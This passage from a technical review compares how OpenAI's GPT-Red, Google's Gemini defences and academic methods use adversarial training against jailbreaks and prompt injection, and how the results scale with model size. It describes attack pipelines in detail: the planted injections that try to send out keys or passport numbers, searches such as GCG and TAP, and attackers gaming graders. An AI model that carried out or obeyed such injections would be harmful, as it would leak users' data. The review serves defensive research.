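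A model's behaviour can reveal some training choices that its documentation omits. If a company had shipped a model trained using R2D2 with its published settings, customers would have noticed within hours that the model refused blunt but harmless requests. Secret use of R2D2 as published is therefore very unlikely. A company could still have used a retuned version, or CAT with a gentler loss, and users might not have been able to tell.

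Researchers could look for a more specific trace of adversarial training in open-weight models by shifting a model's embeddings slightly, as CAT does in training. They could then compare how easily this produces harmful replies in the released model and in a version of the same base model given only ordinary refusal training. Users can't type such an attack, so a developer would have little reason to defend against it for its own sake. Unusually strong resistance would therefore suggest training with CAT or a similar method, although other safety training might produce some of it too. Outsiders can't run this test on closed models because they don't have the weights.

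The hidden-adoption view is right that closed developers' documents lag behind practice by months, so a count of published mentions will understate use of the general idea. But OpenAI's eventual disclosure described an attacker that writes text, trained with reinforcement learning, which does not support the claim that companies have been running the academic algorithms in secret.

### A disclosure that would settle it

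In a few lines of a system card, a company could disclose whether it uses adversarial training, without publishing any attacks. It would say whether post-training included inputs found by searching for attacks on the model's current weights, and whether that search changed text, embeddings or internal activations. It would also give the share of post-training prompts or compute used for this, and name the first released model trained this way.

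The most useful line would cover methods that the company tried and dropped, and why. Outsiders would learn more from a sentence such as "we tested embedding-space adversarial training on a production-scale model and stopped because refusals of harmless requests rose" than from any number of reports that don't mention the method, and attackers could use almost none of it. Rivals might also learn something, so competition would still be a reason to leave it out. If the company did leave it out, an outside auditor with access to the training code could confirm the company's answers and publish only a yes or no for each method.

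## Whether developers rejected adversarial training or rebuilt it

OpenAI and Google have each described training released models on attacks found by automated search. Both used attacks written as text and worked mainly on prompt injection, whereas R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training target jailbreaks. Neither company reports trying one of the academic algorithms on a production model and dropping it. The published record is therefore better evidence that developers rebuilt adversarial training than that they tested the academic version and rejected it.

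### How GPT-Red searches for an attack

Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teamer, from the weights of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. GPT-Red can write files and run code in a terminal. It can also send a draft attack to the defender, the model it is trying to break, and get back a record of what the defender did. The record can include the defender's token probabilities and comments from judge models.

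With these tools, GPT-Red can draft an attack, see how it fails, edit the file and try again. It can also write a program that tests many variants at once. In one exercise it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

Wallace and colleagues tested how much an attacker with fixed weights gains from seeing the results of its earlier attempts. They gave it the same number of queries with this feedback and without it, when every attempt was independent. It broke more test cases with feedback, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

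The rules limit GPT-Red to roughly what a real outsider could do. It may change one tool response, such as a single search result, or a few unprivileged files. It typically sees the user's latest message and the original content of whatever it may edit. It never gets the defender's weights or gradients, but it does get token probabilities, which most outsiders wouldn't have. Programs and judge models reject attacks that break the rules, for example by ignoring a tool's required output format.

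### The self-play loop

GPT-Red trains at the same time as the models it attacks. Suppose a defender has to make slides from a folder of downloaded market reports, and GPT-Red's goal is to get a secret access key sent to an outside server. One round has seven steps:

1. The algorithm draws a task, with its conversation and files, and picks a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, here one of the market reports. It gives GPT-Red its goal and the facts that it may know.
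3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits one attack. The algorithm discards the test runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is legitimate. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. The algorithm puts the attack into the report, and the defender carries on from there.
6. Graders check whether the key was sent and whether the defender finished the slides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to their rewards.

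GPT-Red, the attacker, is rewarded when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender must ignore the planted instructions and still complete the user's task, so it can't do well by simply refusing. R2D2 and CAT, by contrast, reward only a fixed refusal.

In the jailbreak environments, GPT-Red steers a conversation towards forbidden help over one or more turns. A rubric measures how close the defender's answer is to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise that score and the defender to lower it. Two filters prevent cheating. One removes attacks that already contain the harmful material and need only a superficial change to it, such as a translation. The other removes conversations that no plausible user would have, which would probably exclude most of the gibberish suffixes that R2D2 trains on.

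An attacker can overfit just as a defender can. In early runs against a single defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues responded by adding many defenders, including some that were robust to different kinds of attack, so that the attacker had to find each one's weakness. They then trained an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights and tested the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them.

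In a smaller experiment to isolate the value of self-play, Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5-series model against three attackers: a prompted model with fixed weights, the same kind of model with the query tool, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to held-out direct injections. During training, that attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and then fell as the defender learned to resist each new strategy.

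### Tasks, instruction ranks and compute

Most of the training environments are ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used to make its models more capable. The algorithm interrupts a tool call and lets GPT-Red edit part of the result. This provides many realistic situations without anyone writing attack scenarios by hand. The situations cover web research, email and calendars, function calls and coding. Some attacks have to be images, such as an altered receipt or an advertisement on a web page, and GPT-Red makes these with an image generator.

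The direct injections rely on the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages first, followed by messages from the developer, the user and tools. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranking source. Shah and colleagues describe this hierarchy as a defence designed specifically for prompt injections, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.1 to follow it.

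IH-Challenge, a 2026 training dataset from OpenAI, turns the instruction hierarchy into a game. Each example has an instruction in a high-ranking message and a slot in a lower-ranking one for the attacker to fill. A program can easily check many of the instructions, such as never revealing a PIN or always replying in a fixed data format. This avoids the need for a formula for harm, which nobody has, and it resembles the narrow, checkable tasks that Schwinn and colleagues recommended to academics.

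Attackers also learned to fool grading programs by exploiting ambiguous rules. For example, when the system message banned unusual symbols and the grader counted Chinese characters as unusual, attackers asked for an answer in Chinese.

GPT-Red used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Part of that compute went to ordinary tasks, to keep GPT-Red good at following instructions. The researchers told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*) that they had been working on the model for more than a year.

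In the post announcing the work, Wallace and colleagues explain that GPT-Red finished training before it generated the injections used to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 was not part of the self-play loop. They don't specify whether GPT-Red attacked successive checkpoints of GPT-5.6 or supplied injections prepared in advance. Only attacking successive checkpoints would be adversarial training in the strict sense. Either way, GPT-5.6 benefited from a very large-scale search against other models.

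### What OpenAI measured

All the results below are OpenAI's own measurements.

| Test | Model attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios from a 2025 public competition on indirect injection | GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, human testers in 13% |
| GPT-Red attacking in the same setting | GPT-5.6 | under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | GPT-5.6 | none succeeded, after correcting one grading error |
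| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 | resistance rose from 5.2% to 95.9% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | GPT-5.6 | resistance between just over 50% and 89% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% succeeded |

The comparison with human testers favours GPT-Red because it could test attacks on the defender before submitting them. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to produce one attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could test attacks with the query tool. Training improved the results further. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

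The 84% is the share of scenarios that GPT-Red broke, while the 4% is an average over attempts, so the two can't be compared directly. At a success rate of 4%, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1-0.96^{10}$, or about 34%. Attempts on the same scenario are not really independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but an attacker who can keep trying still has a much better chance than 4%.

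GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so its resistance to GPT-Red partly measures how well it learned to handle that particular attacker. Hu and colleagues' tests of distributional adversarial training have the same weakness.

The held-out sets are more informative. For one, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. For others, it withheld whole datasets and the domain of agentic coding from training. The model resisted most of these attacks, but nearly half of those in the hardest set may have succeeded. These rates overstate the danger to users because OpenAI chose attacks that had previously worked and ran the tests without the product's outer safeguards.

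The company also told MIT Technology Review that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6. A failure rate of up to about 23% against the strongest attacks fits the held-out results better than the 0.05% figure.

No comparison between released models isolates the effect of GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways and intermediate models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The self-play experiment on the small model isolates the effect better, but it covers only direct injections.

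In the announcement, Wallace and colleagues cite thorough tests of general capabilities and over-refusal to support their claim that GPT-5.6 lost no usefulness, but they give no scores. The paper lists over-refusal tests among its evaluations but reports no results from them, and it does not compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The claim may well be true, since a company with OpenAI's traffic would notice a general loss of usefulness, but outsiders cannot check it.

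The results also provide little evidence about jailbreaks, the problem the academic papers were meant to solve, because OpenAI trained GPT-Red less on jailbreaks than on injections.

### Gemini and Claude

Google disclosed its version more than a year before GPT-Red. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used automated attacks to train Gemini 2.5. In the tests, an attacker plants instructions in an email or calendar event, and the attack succeeds if the model uses one of its tools to send out private information, such as a passport number.

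Shi and colleagues ran three searches for such instructions. Beam Search repeatedly adds random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps those that make the harmful action more likely. Actor-Critic uses one language model to propose attacks and another to suggest improvements. TAP is a version of the tree search used in the CHASE tests. They also tried GCG, the suffix search inside R2D2, but dropped it in preliminary testing because Beam Search was more efficient at finding attacks that worked across different prompts. This is the clearest documented case of a developer rejecting part of an academic method, although Google was evaluating GCG as an attack, not R2D2 as a training method.

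To build the training data, they:

1. wrote a large and varied set of conversations in which a model uses tools;
2. ran the three searches, then had a language model rewrite the successful attacks into many thousands of new ones;
3. added a warning to the prompt so that the model would produce a safe response, and used a classifier to keep only the responses that carried out the user's request.

Gemini 2.5 then learned to give those responses without the warning. To limit any loss of quality, Shi and colleagues deliberately used the model's own replies, which kept the training data close to its normal behaviour. CAT's fixed refusal sentence has no such connection to what the model would otherwise say. Google also applied reinforcement learning against attacks, but the report gives few details.

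The table shows the success rate, in percent, of each search's best attack on conversations it had not been tuned on. Gemini 2.5's adversarial training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool | Search | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| | Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| | Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| | Actor-Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
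| | Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%. This is in percentage points, since the average in these figures falls from 89.4% to 42.1%. Protection was strongest against random tokens and weakest against fluent text, as with R2D2 in the small-model tests. TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar tool.

A simple warning in the prompt reduced the TAP attack's success rate more than adversarial training did. The warning cut the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, and combining it with the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 lowered the rate to 6.2%. Google concluded that adversarial training is a necessary layer of defense but not a sufficient one.

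Google tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the older model and 18% on the newer one. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had run only this test. This is a reason for caution about GPT-5.6's perfect score on the old human-written attacks.

Gemini's developers reject the idea that adversarial training always makes a model less useful. They point out that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on the public LMArena leaderboard, level with other top models. The score is evidence that the training didn't severely damage the model, but it can't show whether the model would have scored slightly higher without it.

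Gemini 2.5 clearly trained on attack data, which Shi and colleagues count as adversarial training because they use the term for any method that trains on adversarial data. It is less certain that the model had adversarial training in the strict sense, because Google found the attacks it described in detail by searching against the previous generation of Gemini. McKenzie and colleagues wrote that major developers had not publicly adopted adversarial training. That may be true for jailbreaks, but the report by Shi and colleagues shows that it is not true for prompt injection, at least in the loose sense.

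In Google DeepMind's wider safety paper, Shah and colleagues call adversarial training the basic defence against jailbreaks but not "a silver bullet". They describe latent adversarial training as a more general method, but do not say that Google uses either method on Gemini. They doubt that training can ever make a model fully robust, because the problem remains largely unsolved for image classifiers after about 9,000 papers.

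There is less evidence about Claude. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training by reinforcement learning. They describe this common practice as rewarding a model for resisting malicious inputs from human testers, prompted language models or real attacks. This one-sentence description from a competitor supports placing Claude among the models trained on attack data, but it doesn't indicate that an attacker learns alongside the model.

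### The academic work that GPT-Red resembles

OpenAI drew on a different branch of academic research, in which an attacking and a defending language model train against each other. Wallace and colleagues name two such papers as the closest to theirs. The earlier one, by Ma and colleagues in 2023, describes red-team models that evolve in games between several agents over many rounds. It appeared before R2D2, so developers who wanted to train against attacks in 2024 already had an alternative to suffix search.

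The other is by Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, who let a single model play both roles. Their game has the same structure as the min-max objective for images:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,\big].$$

The attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $y_A$, the defender $\pi_D$ writes a reply $y_D$, and a reward model gives the exchange a score $r$ between −1 and 1. The attacker tries to lower the score and the defender tries to raise it. The minimum and maximum are swapped compared with adversarial training for image classifiers, where the classifier minimises a loss.

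Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt. The defender can always score zero by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. The attacker is already using the prompts that lower the score most, so no other prompt can bring it below that average. Every prompt therefore scores at least zero, which counts as safe.

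The proof assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in practice, and that the reward model scores safety correctly. It also guarantees little about usefulness, because a model that refuses every request is safe too.

Their training rewards the defender for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and penalizes it for the opposite. The attacker starts from a harmful or harmless seed request and disguises it, so a harmless seed becomes a prompt that looks dangerous. The attacker's reward is the reverse of the defender's, so it can also win by provoking an unnecessary refusal. A model trained with their method would have lost reward for declining to tell a story, but R2D2 has no equivalent penalty for unnecessary refusals.

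Liu and colleagues tested the method on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion weights. On models that had already had safety training, it cut attack success rates by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks. Self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those from an attacker facing an unchanging defender, because that attacker tended to reuse a few patterns. Models trained on the game alone rarely refused harmless requests but were worse at conversation, so the researchers mixed in ordinary answers that the model itself had written, the same remedy that CAT needed for a more severe side effect.

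Wallace and colleagues say they scaled up this work with a much wider range of environments and targets. Their design differs in that GPT-Red is a separate model rather than the defender in another role, can test an attack many times before submitting it, and faces a population of defenders. OpenAI also moved the main focus from harmful requests to hidden instructions.

### Academic and production training side by side

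| Method | Who writes the attack | What the attack alters | What training rewards | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | a gradient-guided token search | the prompt's text, mostly by adding a suffix | one fixed refusal | 128 GPU-hours |
| CAT | a few gradient steps | the prompt's embeddings | one fixed refusal | under one GPU-hour |
| Latent adversarial training | a few gradient steps | internal activations | varied refusals | under three GPU-hours |
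| Self-play, Liu and colleagues | the defended model, playing attacker | the whole prompt | refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | models of 3 to 14 billion weights |
| Gemini 2.5 | automated searches, most of them using language models | content that a tool retrieves | completing the user's task | many thousands of attacks, compute unpublished |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red | a tool response, file or lower-ranking message | completing the user's task, or obeying the higher-ranking instruction | GPT-Red's training alone took about as much compute as a GPT-5 model's reinforcement learning |

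The upper and lower rows differ most in the third and fourth columns. CAT and latent adversarial training alter numbers inside the model because that makes the attack fast to compute. Google and OpenAI kept the attack in text and used the extra computation needed to search for it. They also rewarded the model for finishing its task, which was possible because a prompt injection arrives in the middle of a legitimate one.

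Academic runs remain small. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) includes latent adversarial training as a comparison method. The training lasts 500 steps, updates each attack 16 times, and changes only small add-on matrices, so a production team could run it in an afternoon.

### What the record implies for the five explanations

The evidence gives the least support to the compute explanation. GPT-Red took much more compute than the 10% to 40% rise in post-training cost estimated earlier for the academic methods, although OpenAI can spread it over several models. Google's searches needed roughly 1,600 to 12,500 queries to find their best attacks on Gemini 2.5, and Shi and colleagues estimate that an outsider could have found a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash for under $10. These companies can evidently afford to search for text attacks against a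 production model.

CAT may have been seen as slow even though it had already removed the slow computation. Liu and colleagues list Xhonneux and colleagues' paper on CAT among earlier approaches that were "prohibitively slow", alongside searches that take hours per attack. Since specialists in adversarial training made this mistake, engineers at a large developer could have made it too, but there is no record that they did.

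The cost explanation holds only for staff time. OpenAI's researchers worked for more than a year, and a team at Google built attacks, data and graders. The companies chose to make these large investments for prompt injection, which suggests that they expected more from this work than from adapting CAT.

Developers seem to have treated lost usefulness as a real problem and learned to design around it. Shi and colleagues cite work on latent adversarial training by Sheshadri and colleagues among studies that found a small but noticeable loss, so Google knew about it. Google responded by training on replies close to the model's own, and OpenAI by rewarding task completion. Both approaches suit prompt injection particularly well, because an agent that ignores a planted instruction and finishes the user's task is both safer and more useful. With jailbreaks, developers still have to distinguish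 a novelist from someone posing as one, and any shift in where they draw that line reduces either safety or usefulness. Lost usefulness therefore remains a plausible reason that few academic methods for jailbreak training reached production, and neither company has published evidence that it avoided the loss there.

Both developers confirm that protection tends to be narrow. Gemini 2.5 resisted old attacks well but new ones much less, and Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red because models trained on limited collections of attacks soon overfit. The companies responded by generating more varied attacks. GPT-5.6's results on held-out domains suggest that variety helps, but a sizeable share of strong attacks still works. Academic researchers have reached the same diagnosis. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) calls the narrow range of behaviours in the training attacks a fundamental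 limitation of latent methods and proposes a version that doesn't aim at a chosen harmful reply.

The evidence most strongly supports the view that academics studied the wrong attacks. When Google and OpenAI invested in adversarial training, they focused on attackers who plant text in emails and web pages and have no access to gradients, and they measured success by what the model did. Shi and colleagues argue that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions, because the instructions often look legitimate. Training Gemini with CAT to refuse every request in HarmBench would not have solved this problem. GPT-Red's smaller amount of jailbreak training is consistent with the same priorities, but it may also mean that OpenAI relies more on classifiers for jailbreaks or that it started with injections.

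Hidden adoption explains less than it seemed to. OpenAI was months late in disclosing when it began adversarial training, but Google had described its own openly in May 2025. A search of system cards for R2D2 or CAT would have missed both companies' work, because they reported it in security papers and under the heading of prompt injection. Shi and colleagues discuss CAT and latent adversarial training as "alternative pathways" to the one they took, a description that a developer secretly using either method would have had little reason to give.

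Outsiders would benefit most from a comparison of a released model with an otherwise identical one trained without the attacks, scored on both robustness and ordinary tasks, but the companies still withhold it. OpenAI ran a similar experiment on its small defender model and published only the robustness results.

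## Whether results on small models carry over to frontier models

OpenAI and Google trained very large models on attacks found by automated search, but they used their own methods, so their results don't show whether R2D2, CAT or latent adversarial training would work at that size. The original jailbreak tests of those three methods used open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Developers rarely publish the size of their products, but in *SecPO*, a paper on training against prompt injection, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) estimate that GPT-5.5 is at least 100 times the size of their own 27-billion-weight model. That would be at least 2.7 trillion weights, nearly 400 times as many as in the Mistral model that Mazeika and colleagues used for R2D2.

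The training set-ups differ too. Xhonneux and colleagues updated only small add-on matrices and stored each weight in 4 bits to save memory. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train frontier products, which reason at length before they answer.

### How each difference could matter

A larger model might learn the general rule behind a refusal from fewer attacked examples. But it also follows more languages, encodings and long documents, which gives an attacker more ways to phrase a request. Some settings would also need retuning. Each step of CAT's attack changes all $k$ entries of a token's embedding by the same amount $\alpha$, so it moves the token a distance of $\alpha\sqrt{k}$. If a larger model's embeddings are four times as wide, each step is twice as long, and a search tuned on a small model becomes coarser.

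The 4-bit weights are the least worrying difference. Because each weight is rounded to one of 16 values, the attack and the correction both work on a slightly inaccurate copy of the model. A company that trains at higher precision would avoid that error and should do no worse. Updating only add-on matrices limits how much training can change the model, which helps preserve its usefulness but could leave more of the harmful behaviour in place.

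The published methods are harder to apply to reasoning models. R2D2 and CAT teach a model to begin its reply with a refusal, but a reasoning model begins with its reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens. Training it to refuse at the very start keeps it from first working out that a request is harmless, while training only the final answer may let an attack succeed in the reasoning before it. Reasoning can also help the defender, since a 2025 study found that giving a model more compute while it answers can reliably make it more robust. But it gives attackers something new to imitate, as GPT-5.1's poor results against fake reasoning showed.

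Reinforcement learning could make a method better, because it can reward a useful reply instead of a fixed refusal, or worse, because it usually gives one score to the whole reply. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of whole-reply scoring on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. Half of the training examples contained a planted instruction, and a judge model scored whether the reply obeyed it. The other half were ordinary requests, on which a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

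They then attacked the trained model with PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. PISmith succeeded on 97.9% of test cases before the training and on 61.2% afterwards, when it had ten attempts at each case. Average usefulness fell from 88.1% to 83.1%. Peng and colleagues blame the practice of giving each reply a single score. A reply may answer the user's question and then obey the planted instruction in its last sentence, and a single score doesn't show which part was wrong.

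Their alternative, SecOPD, scores each token separately. The model being trained writes a reply to a prompt that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the same prompt without the injection and rates every token $z_t$ of that reply:

$$A_t = \log \pi_0(z_t \mid \text{clean prompt}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid \text{attacked prompt}, z_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $z_{<t}$ is the tokens already written. A token that makes sense only as a response to the injection is unlikely under the clean prompt, so its score is negative and training makes it less likely. SecOPD cut PISmith's success rate to 9.0% and kept average usefulness at 88.1%.

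Some of the failures behind the average are odd. Peng and colleagues read 46 mathematics problems that the original model had solved and the SecOPD model had not. Only four involved bad reasoning, while in 20 the SecOPD model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer. SecOPD can also score reasoning tokens, but the main results don't separate performance with reasoning from performance without it.

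### What size does to robustness

In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues compared models within six families, from 7 to 70 billion weights, and found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks. Attack success rates were similar within a family but varied greatly between families, so they concluded that training data and methods mattered far more than size. The largest models did fail more often on requests for copyrighted text, probably because small models couldn't reproduce the text at all. The models are now old, and because the study tested them as their developers released them, it doesn't show whether adversarial training works better or worse as a model grows.

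More recent evidence also links capability only weakly to robustness. In a talk, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, described a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan (Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*). Models that did better on a hard science exam were slightly harder to break, but exam scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). Davies calls the exam a flawed measure of capability.

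Davies attributes the gains to effort by developers. His team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. That comparison is rough, because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. A comparison within one model is more persuasive, because size can't explain the difference. That model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Davies mentions separate classifiers and extra training as forms of investment but doesn't say how much each contributed. His team has still broken every model it has tried.

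The closest study of adversarial training and model size is FAR.AI's *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). It mainly uses classifiers, because a classifier's answer is simply right or wrong. The researchers took two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, replaced each model's output layer with one that chose between two labels, and fine-tuned the models on tasks such as detecting spam. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights.

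Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. The GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues then ran adversarial training in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more total computation, because each round required more.

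Larger models also kept more of their protection when the attack differed from the one used in training, which put the adversarial tokens at the end of the text. When an attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model resisted tokens placed at the beginning. This suggests that the narrow protection seen in small chat models might widen somewhat with model size, within limits.

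Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when both sides spend more. They plotted the attack compute $A$ needed for a 2% success rate on spam against the compute $D$ spent on adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. The points for each model size lie near a line, so

$$A \approx c\,D^{s}, \qquad s < 1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for illustration, a defender who quadrupled its training compute would only double the compute an attacker needed. Added compute therefore favoured the attacker at every size tested. But $c$ rose with model size, so defenders of larger models started from a better position. Howe and colleagues infer that, if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

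Applying these results to frontier models is a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments is hundreds of times smaller than GPT-5.5's estimated size, and a spam filter has only two possible answers, while a chatbot can do harm in many ways. The attacks were also all suffixes. Howe and colleagues point out that embedding and latent attacks find adversarial examples with less compute, which might favor the defender more, but they didn't test them. Still, nothing in these results suggests that adversarial training stops working as models grow.

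### Meta-SecAlign, a defence released at 70 billion weights

Research on prompt injection includes tests on larger models. SecAlign, an earlier training defence, had seemed to reduce usefulness very little. But when Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied it to Llama 3.3 70B and tested a wider range of tasks, the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks that a model completes by using tools, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

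They traced much of the damage to a shortcut. SecAlign always planted the injection at the end of the untrusted data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model replied with nothing. Meta-SecAlign makes two changes:

- It plants about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and half at the end.
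- It trains on replies that the undefended model wrote itself, instead of replies from an outdated model.

Each training example pairs an ordinary request with data into which the algorithm has inserted an unrelated instruction. A preference loss trains the model to favour replies that answer the user over replies that obey the inserted instruction. Untrusted data also gets its own message type, so the model can tell it from the user's instructions. Training the 70-billion-weight version took 7 hours on 8 H200 GPUs, and the researchers released the weights under a licence that allows commercial use.

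Meta-SecAlign completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, more than the original model did, for reasons that Chen and colleagues can't fully explain. Its largest loss across eight usefulness tests was 2.7 points. Fixed injections succeeded in 1.9% of AgentDojo cases, down from 14.7%.

Meta-SecAlign trains on attack data, but it is not adversarial training in the strict sense because it never searches for injections that make the current model fail. It is weak against attackers who do search for them. The next table gives GCG's success rate at planting an instruction in 208 prompts and win rates on two usefulness tests, all in percent.

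| Model | Training | GCG success | AlpacaEval2 | SEP usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | original | 87.0 | 31.2 | 51.4 |
| | SecAlign | 28.8 | 30.7 | 44.1 |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 20.7 | 31.0 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | original | 98.1 | 44.2 | 62.1 |
| | SecAlign | 53.8 | 38.7 | 51.6 |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 47.1 | 44.7 | 60.4 |

SecAlign lowered the AlpacaEval2 score of a model with 8 billion weights by half a point and that of a model with 70 billion by 5.5 points, so testing only the small model would have underestimated the damage. Both recipes also protected the larger model much less well against GCG. Size may not be the only reason, because the two models come from different Llama releases and the training settings differed. Even so, this is the most direct published evidence that a result at 8 billion weights may not hold at 70 billion.

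Meta-SecAlign did poorly in later tests with stronger attacks. Peng and colleagues found that the PISmith attack succeeded 94.0% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe, almost as often as against the undefended model. The later tests aren't fully independent, because Sizhe Chen and David Wagner worked on Meta-SecAlign and on the newer SecOPD and SecPO, whose results look better when Meta-SecAlign does worse. However, an outside group developed PISmith, and the Meta-SecAlign paper also acknowledges that strong adaptive attacks still work.

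### SecPO and the step from 8 to 27 billion weights

SecPO is more relevant to this question because it does use adversarial training. For each training example, one language model proposes 8 injections, the current version of the defended model replies to each, and a judge model scores the replies. This repeats for 30 rounds, with the best injection carried into the next round, for a total of 240 attempts per example. With 19,157 examples, that is about 4.6 million attempts. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200s, or 288 GPU-hours.

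Chen, Peng and colleagues also tried the faster, embedding-based search that CAT uses and did not find it effective. This is one of the few published reports of researchers trying that approach for prompt injection and dropping it, although the team was largely academic and the model was small.

SecPO changes the loss as well. Meta-SecAlign's preference loss measures progress against the undefended model's response to the *attacked* prompt, and so ties the new model to one that obeys injections. SecPO compares it with the undefended model's response to the *clean* prompt instead:

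$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x')}{\pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x')} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(\hat{y} \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \log\big(1+e^{-\beta m}\big).$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ is the same prompt with the injection, $y$ is the preferred reply, $\hat{y}$ is the rejected reply and $\beta$ is a constant. Training lowers the loss by raising $m$. The goal is a model that behaves as if the injection weren't there.

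To train Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers reused the injections found against the 8-billion-weight model instead of repeating the search, which cut training to 56 GPU-hours. The table shows success rates and average usefulness on six tests, in percent. The genetic search and TAP had up to 800 attempts per case, and PISmith had 10.

| Model | Training | Fixed attacks | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith | Usefulness |
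|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | original | 98.1 | 100 | 100 | 98.7 | 46.9 |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 1.8 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 | 47.3 |
| | SecPO | 1.4 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | original | 98.9 | 100 | 100 | 98.1 | 88.9 |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.9 | 93.7 | 90.1 | 94.0 | 88.4 |
| | SecPO | 1.8 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 89.1 |

The results in the fixed-attack column depend heavily on the set-up. For the same recipe on the same 27-billion-weight model, the Meta-SecAlign paper reports 6.4% and Peng and colleagues report 28.9%. Defences differ much more in the adaptive columns, where SecPO did about as well at 27 billion weights as at 8 billion. On 80 AgentDojo cases, the genetic search succeeded 8.8% of the time against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. With so few cases, the true rate for SecPO could be anywhere from about 4% to 17%.

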